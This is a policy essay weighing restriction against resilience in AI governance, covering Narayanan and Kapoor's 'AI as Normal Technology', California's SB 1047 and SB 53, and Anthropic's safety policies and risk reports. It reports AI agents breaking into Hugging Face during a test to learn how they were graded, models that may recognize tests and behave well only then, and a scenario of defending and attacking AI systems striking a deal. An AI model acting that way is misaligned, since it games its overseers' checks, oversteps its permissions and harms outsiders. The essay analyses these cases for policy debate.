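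The history of export controls partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that controls on software and data have done far worse than controls on physical goods. This record is discouraging for export controls on model weights, but less so for controls on AI chips, which are physical goods.

More surprisingly, they claim that nonproliferation would make AI more dangerous in the long run. They promised in 2024 to defend this claim, and the 2025 essay gives several reasons for it. With few models on the market, thousands of banks and hospitals would depend on the same one, and a single flaw would expose them all. Worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Defenders would also lose useful tools. If developers train their models not to look for flaws in software,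 a hospital can't use them to check its own systems, but a determined attacker can still train a model without that limit.

Restriction would leave safety research to the employees of a few companies, since only they would have full access to the best models. It could even encourage developers to give AI more power. For example, a company might let its chatbot read people's search histories to judge whether they mean harm.

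Finally, a government that relies on restriction may neglect its other defenses. It would then be badly exposed if someone leaked a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one.

### Would restriction raise the risk?

Suppose an attacker has to get past four independent defenses, each of which stops 60% of attacks. About 2.6% of attacks get past all four (0.4⁴), while 5% would get past a single defense that stops 95%, so the four weaker defenses together stop more attacks than the single stronger one.

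But a government can use both resilience and restriction. If a restriction keeps dangerous models from 95% of attackers and the four defenses stay as they are, only 0.13% of attacks succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need to show that restriction weakens the other defenses enough to outweigh its benefit. If each of the four defenses now stops only 40% of attacks, but the restriction still stops 95% of attackers, 0.65% of attacks succeed, a quarter of the rate without the restriction. If the restriction stops only half of attackers, 6.5% of attacks succeed, more than double the rate without it.

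So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that restrictions raise the risk, but that depends on how much would get past a restriction and how much it would damage other defenses, and nobody has measured either. They have useful precedents for ordinary cyberattacks, such as the Windows worms, but none for an AI that escapes control, so their own objection to extinction forecasts applies to this claim too. A rule about the burden of proof might still count against restrictions, but it isn't evidence that they raise the risk.

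The argument also applies to some restrictions much more than others. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply Scott Alexander co-wrote, calls it a straw man to suggest that safety groups want to ban open models and leave the big companies alone. Most of the restrictions it discusses would apply to large companies, or to the United States and China together. These would reduce the power of the leading developers and help open models catch up, whereas a license that only three companies could afford would do the opposite.

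The AI Futures Project also doubts that spreading a technology widely helps a government respond to surprises. It argues that after a terrorist attack, a government could tighten financial sanctions more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a fair objection to the idea that decentralization always increases resilience. But the failure of any one large bank does more damage, so a government has to weigh that risk against easier regulation.

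### What counts as extraordinary intervention

The May 2026 essay is a reply to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). In that article, the journalist Derek Thompson called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best and wisest things he had read about AI, but asked what would follow if it was wrong. He accepted that AI had so far affected jobs and growth much as earlier technologies did. But he thought AI's abilities emerge in ways even its developers don't foresee, and that this could justify "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

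Thompson didn't define "extraordinary", so Narayanan and Kapoor suggest three signs of it: the government acts on harms it expects but hasn't yet seen, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, and bypasses the usual process, for instance with an emergency order. An intervention with more of these signs needs a stronger justification. Voluntary testing before a model's release would have few of them, while an emergency ban on open models would have all three.

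The second sign works well for misuse, where a criminal uses a company's product to do harm, but it fits loss of control badly. If a developer's own system escapes and attacks someone, the developer is the most obvious party to restrict.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede a good deal to Thompson. They argue that AI will change the economy slowly, but grant that attackers needn't wait for organizations to adapt. They accept that language models have made it easier to find flaws in software, although automated tools were already far better at this than unaided people. They expect a difficult transition in which hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk. They also say that restricting access to the most capable models might help briefly, but open models are only months behind.

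Delaying a model's release by a few months could help if defenders use the time. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and an equally capable open model will appear six months later. If hospitals can use the first model immediately and need four months to repair their systems, delaying its general release protects them. If the repairs take two years, the delay helps much less. Restriction and resilience therefore complement each other more than Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast suggests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report funded by the Future of Life Institute, recommends both. It proposes delaying broad access to abilities that favor attackers and warns that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks."

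Narayanan and Kapoor worry that temporary restrictions will grow. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for years, a government would have to control open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. They also recall that the US government once treated encryption software as a weapon under export rules and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later gave up most of these controls, and encryption now protects online banking. This history is a good warning about overreach, but someone who fears that AI could escape control will reasonably ask whether encryption was ever comparably dangerous.

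Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of why governments have neglected resilience is mostly about the United States. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and find money, agencies to work together, and someone to get warnings quickly to thousands of hospitals and schools. Decades of added procedures and veto points have made the federal government bad at this. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, and it is satisfying to make the companies that create a risk pay for it.

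This account is convincing, but it creates a problem for their proposal. Even if resilience is a better policy than restriction for a competent government, it may be worse for one that can't carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the government should become more competent, which would help with every later technology too. In November 2026, however, they and a colleague still described resilience as the most neglected part of society's defenses (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). A government deciding whether a restriction is necessary can't count on protection it hasn't built.

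### If AI isn't a normal technology

The AI Futures Project agrees with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and calls them "maybe 75% allies". But it expects that AI systems will start to improve themselves within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be able to defeat ordinary safeguards. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from most criminals, but nothing you do to your laptop will protect you from the Israeli intelligence service Mossad. The project would therefore concentrate on making sure that powerful AI systems don't want to harm people.

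In the example with four defenses, only 2.6% of attacks succeeded because the defenses failed independently. If there is a 10% chance that AI becomes capable enough to get past all four at once, the chance of a successful attack rises to about 12%, and adding more defenses of the same kind can't bring it below 10%. Using AI for defense may not help either, because the defenders' systems could also be misaligned. The AI Futures Project imagines the two sides' systems making a deal with each other.

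This exposes a weakness in the term "no regret". A whistleblower law helps whether or not AI is normal, so a government won't regret passing it. But if the government does nothing else and AI turns out to be uncontrollable, it may face the kind of enormous regret that the minimax regret rule is meant to limit. Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy robust if it is helpful, or at least harmless, when its assumptions are wrong. For a danger this serious, a government also needs to know how much protection its policies would give in the worst case.

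Narayanan and Kapoor argue for putting less weight on the worst case because catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help settle it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, they think a 10% chance of nuclear war mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is, so further study won't change it much.

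The AI Futures Project replies that the two cases differ only in degree. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, sometimes by a factor of ten, and new facts about a leader's plans could settle that question as well. The group also objects to ignoring a risk because the risk is speculative. It gives the example of March 2020, when Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread, while "base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely but couldn't say why. Cowen was leaning toward the growthers, who turned out to be right.

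Both sides draw too much from the distinction. Narayanan and Kapoor never say that governments should ignore speculative risks. Their own example suggests the opposite, since astronomers responded to YR4 by pointing more telescopes at it. But the astronomers had seven years before the possible impact and needed only a few months of observations. *Converging Risks* suggests a question closer to the real disagreement: will the evidence arrive before it is too late to change course? The AI Futures Project thinks it may not. But its timetable is also a forecast, and a government could fairly ask it for evidence before adopting anything as expensive as a pause.

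The case for resilience doesn't depend on AI being a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, rejects nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the nature of AI but accepts that their conclusions about resilience could still be right. It considers engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic threat, and a person could use AI to make one even if the AI never escaped human control. DNA screening would help against that threat however fast AI improves, though it would help less against a government with its own laboratories.

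### How the predictions of 2025 have fared

The economic predictions have done fairly well so far. In May 2026, more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, Thompson noted that growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure adoption by hours of use. They cite a study by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Surveys that count users can give a different impression, because they include a lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a week. The AI Futures Project cites one such survey, in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

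They were less successful at predicting AI's abilities. In 2025 they expected few real-world intellectual tasks in which AI would outperform people by as much as it does in chess. Mathematics now looks like a clear exception. In November 2026, the AI model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. The 2025 essay also described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. By July 2026, Narayanan was telling an audience of AI researchers that abilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly (*What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan 2026).

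Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Alpöge worked with Claude, and that AI should be compared with people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this comparison makes the claim true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the team. In chess, a person working with a computer could beat the best computers for some years, but by about 2013 the person had nothing to add.

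Two of their predictions were specific enough to test. They said that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that both predictions are already failing, but its evidence doesn't show that. It cites Forecasting Research Institute figures that put language models about 20% behind superforecasters, with parity expected by mid-2027. This makes the forecasting prediction doubtful, but it hasn't failed yet, and parity alone wouldn't refute it. On persuasion, the essay cites an experiment in which GPT-4 won most debates against people when it had personal information about them. Changing your mind in a debate doesn't harm you, so the experiment doesn't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. The essay also mentions suicides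 that followed long conversations with chatbots. These are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but a few cases can't show whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a trained person.

They also predicted that AI would generally help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. The so-called "Black October" of 2026 severely tested this prediction, as researchers disclosed one critical software flaw after another. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes this as when AI's cyber risks started to materialize. He says the people responding to these emergencies were strained, but that this "seems like the system working." His best guess is that more people and resources are going into repairs, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have hoped. But he also expects the rise in newly discovered flaws to continue for a long time, so it is too early to say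 which side AI will help more.

The escapes of 2026 are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. In 2025 they argued that a system without common sense would fail in less important settings long before anyone trusted it with serious decisions. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test to find out how the test was being graded, and others attacked a software repository (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*). The tests revealed the problem, as the two had predicted, but only through harm to outsiders.

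Some security experts see nothing abnormal in this. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames badly built test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented, and suggests that Congress require companies to report such incidents. Experts interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) also think familiar controls can largely manage the risk. If they are right, the dangerous behavior was preventable, which supports the view that AI is a normal technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor had expected market forces to be the main reason for companies to keep AI under control, so it is worrying that some of the world's richest AI companies didn't take well-known precautions.

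Their most important prediction was that AI would take over more of AI research gradually, without a sudden leap. In his July talk, Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as self-improving AI. With Bommasani, they have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' first papers. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is improving much faster at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs, than at tasks that require judgment. They plan to repeat the tests regularly as an early warning. If the agents start to pass, governments could still tighten the rules for new models, but they could not recall open models that people had already downloaded.

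## Acting before the evidence is in: California's SB 1047 and Anthropic's safeguards

Early-warning tests like the ones Kapoor and colleagues plan are useful only if someone acts on the results, which are often ambiguous. When they are, a government faces the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, warned of this dilemma and noted that AI sometimes improves in sudden jumps that leave no time to prepare. The 2026 edition adds that AI's abilities change quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly.

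The 2025 edition mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. Developers and governments can decide beforehand which evidence will trigger which safeguard, or require evidence of safety before a model's release. California's legislature passed a bill with both ideas, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic adopted both voluntarily, acted on them in 2025, and dropped the most expensive part in 2026.

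### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing, and modified versions that cost more than $10 million to make. Any company that did business in California would have had to comply, wherever it was based.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and protect the model from theft. It would also have had to be able to switch off every copy it directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained,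 the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

Legislators had already weakened the bill. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, while the final version required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. The state could seek heavy penalties only after someone had suffered harm or when harm was imminent.

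Testing, security and audits would probably have cost little compared with a $100 million training run. Opponents worried more about indirect costs. On the day of the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and put the state's position as the industry's global hub at risk. Open release was a particular concern. Developers wouldn't have had to switch off copies that other people had downloaded, but they might have been liable if someone used one to cause a disaster. Some companies would probably have stopped publishing their models as a result.

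Nobody had a reliable figure for the bill's total cost. If it was $200 million a year, the bill would have broken even by preventing one $500 million harm every two and a half years, or one $10 billion disaster every 50 years. A legislator could therefore have voted for it without any opinion about human extinction, although many of its best-known supporters were worried about that.

Both sides cited the fact that the most dangerous models did not exist yet. A legislative analysis quoted by Druzin and colleagues said the bill aimed to prevent catastrophes from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Wiener thought this was the right time to act. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, he complained that society usually waits for a technology to do harm and then wrings its hands. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI,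 supported him. Opponents replied that nobody could write sensible rules for models they had not seen.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he had several objections to this bill.

Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, released four months later, made this objection look stronger. It was among the best models in the world, yet it had used only about a twenty-fifth of the computing that would have brought it under the bill. Still, a law that misses some dangerous models may be worth having for the ones it covers, and the bill would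 have let officials revise the computing threshold from 2027. Newsom also wanted more than speculation from the bill's supporters, but his own claim that small models "may emerge" as a threat was speculative.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not take into account how people would use a model. It would have applied the same strict standards to a large system that did only basic tasks as to one that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This would be a good criticism of a law about errors in hospitals or hiring, but it is weaker against SB 1047, because someone who wants help with a weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot, and the danger depends on what information the model can provide.

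Newsom's most general objection was that any such law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Demanding evidence is consistent with refusing to wait for a catastrophe, since tests may reveal a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. But SB 1047 would have required developers to run such tests and let auditors check their work, so by vetoing it Newsom gave up one of the best available sources of the evidence he wanted.

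The bill would have required developers to justify releasing a powerful model, but after the veto the legislature again had to justify restricting one, and in the meantime the public had to rely on the companies' own promises. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the companies' commitments admirable but said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public."

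### A law that asks for disclosure

Newsom also asked leading AI experts to advise the state. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more and that outsiders check the disclosures. The experts accepted evidence other than harm that had already happened, pointing out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably what it would do.

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53.

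| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models with over $100 million of training computing | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Before release | Test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a report on the model and its risks |
| If the risk is unreasonable | The developer may not release the model | The law doesn't forbid release |
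| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computing, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also requires developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It protects employees who warn about dangers.

SB 53 was easier to accept than SB 1047 mainly because it requires companies to disclose information but leaves them free to release what they like. The penalties are also smaller. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power for training risked a penalty of up to $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Legislators also didn't have to agree on the odds of catastrophe, because disclosure is useful whether the risk is 10% or practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend incident reporting and whistleblower protection,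 among other policies, for this reason.

Because each developer writes its own plan, however, the law can only be as strict as what companies choose to promise, and a company that faces a fine for breaking its published plan has a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complains that Anthropic was the first developer to write a separate, weaker document for regulators, with no binding commitments about how it uses models internally. In the exchange that followed, quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei defended this approach as necessary for flexibility. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

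### Safeguards for a model that might not need them

Anthropic made its most detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company would need before it trained or released a model that had them. Anthropic first applied the stricter of its two defined sets of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3, in May 2025, to its new model Claude Opus 4.

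The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers said its behavior was different in kind from that of anything they had tested. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter safeguards.

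That was enough to trigger the safeguards. In its announcement, Anthropic explains that a model gets the higher level of protection if it reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet shown that it is far enough below. The company therefore had the burden of proving the model harmless, as it would under a strong precautionary principle. But if it could not do so, it could still release the model with the safeguards.

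Anthropic used other AI models to scan conversations as they happened and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. It paid outsiders to look for ways around these filters. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Because a model's weights take up so much space, slowing down the copying makes a thief more likely to get caught. Copying a terabyte takes less than two minutes at 10 gigabytes a second and almost 12 days at one megabyte a second.

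The filters used a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous, and the filter catches nearly all of these but also blocks one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would then block about 1,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. That is a real nuisance to biologists, so Anthropic allowed exemptions for organizations it had vetted. But the nuisance is small compared with the benefit of preventing an attack that might kill thousands. Anthropic could also remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

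Some later evidence supports the decision. In his October 2026 reply to Calvin, Amodei said that Anthropic had since seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and that it had blocked possible attempts to use them for biological weapons. But the safeguards were less complete than the company thought. In August 2026 it disclosed a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months, as the security blog ai.rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An outsider had little chance of finding the gap sooner.

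### Dropping the promise to pause

The original policy went further than filters and security. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced this promise with a list of measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a second list of more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to following alone.

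Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, its tests put many models in a "zone of ambiguity", where the company can show neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe. Anthropic had hoped that governments and other developers would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, but ambiguous results persuaded hardly anyone. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a company might be unable to achieve the later safeguards alone. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had concluded that protecting a model's weights against the most capable governments was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

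The most important argument is about competitors. Anthropic argues in its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

A pause by one developer could make catastrophe more likely, but only if it raised the risk from the others. Suppose five developers each bring a 1% chance of catastrophe this year, for a total of about 4.9%. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls to about 3.9%. For the pause to make things worse, the risk from each of the other four would have to rise by more than about a quarter. They might become that much more reckless, or losing the paused developer's safety research might add that much risk, but nobody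 has measured either effect. Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up a precaution based on a forecast, and a skeptic could ask it for the kind of evidence that Newsom asked of Wiener.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member explained that Anthropic no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast. But Odysseus had himself tied there because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them. A promise to pause is likewise most useful when competitors are close behind, since that is when a company will most want to continue. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from AI developers worthless.

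In May 2025 ambiguous test results led Anthropic to add safeguards. In February 2026 it cited the same kind of ambiguity as a reason for abandoning its promise to pause. The company can defend both decisions, because it had found that the safeguards came at "reasonable costs", whereas pausing alone might have meant losing its place at the front of the industry. But this means that it accepted the burden of proof when failing to meet it had minor consequences, and gave it up before those consequences became serious. Under the new policy, developers should still make a strong argument that their systems are safe, but a company that can't make one no longer has to stop.

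Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it and OpenAI did after the escapes of 2026. But without a binding promise, the public cannot know in advance what would make either company slow down again.

### Is the risk low, and has anyone shown it?

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a report, published every three to six months, on how dangerous its models are. Outside experts review some of these reports. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

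In METR's October assessment of that estimate, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was probably low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

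This doubt matters because a pass is weaker evidence of alignment if misaligned models often pass too. Suppose there is a 10% prior probability that a model is seriously misaligned, and a well-behaved model always passes the company's tests. If a misaligned model would pass one time in ten, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 1%. If it would pass nine times in ten, because it recognizes the tests and behaves well during them, a pass lowers the probability only to about 9%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

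Limited ability is a good reason to think that a particular model is safe, but that reason stops applying as models improve. Failing to rule out misalignment led to a critical review in October 2026, but it would have triggered stronger protections under a rule like the one Anthropic followed in May 2025.

METR had reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, AI systems that take over research and development. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish this. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

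Outsiders can't easily check these judgments. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR saw much more for a companion study in November, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a legitimate safety reason but also serves its commercial interests.

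### How much evidence is enough?

Many academics share Newsom's view that AI policy should rest on evidence. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this case in *Science* in 2025 and added that governments should use policy to produce more evidence, for instance by requiring companies to disclose more and by protecting independent researchers.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to this way of thinking in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that demanding a very high standard of it leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used calls for more research to delay regulation. The comparison shows how an industry can misuse the demand for evidence, but not that the demand is insincere in the case of AI, or that the danger will turn out to be real,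 as it did with smoking.

Anthropic's own experience gives a stronger reason to think that the wait could last indefinitely. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a trial takes nine months and a new model appears every three, the results are always for a model three generations old. At that pace, a government that required trial results for the latest model before restricting it would never act, however dangerous the models became.

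Developers also hold most of the evidence. A legislature that must prove a danger before it may require tests is in a weak position if only the companies can run them. Casper and his co-authors therefore want the first AI regulations to make companies and governments look for risks and share what they find. SB 53 does some of this. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), would go further and have outside investigators publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge it. She thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" that a company is safe, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control.

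But the lack of settled methods is also a problem for putting the whole burden of proof on developers. If nobody knows how to show that a powerful model is safe, a law that requires conclusive proof of safety would ban such models indefinitely, while one that requires conclusive proof of danger would leave them permanently unrestricted. SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard was meant to fall between the two. Courts have applied that standard for more than a century to doctors, engineers and drivers, who must take sensible precautions but don't have to prove that nothing will go wrong.
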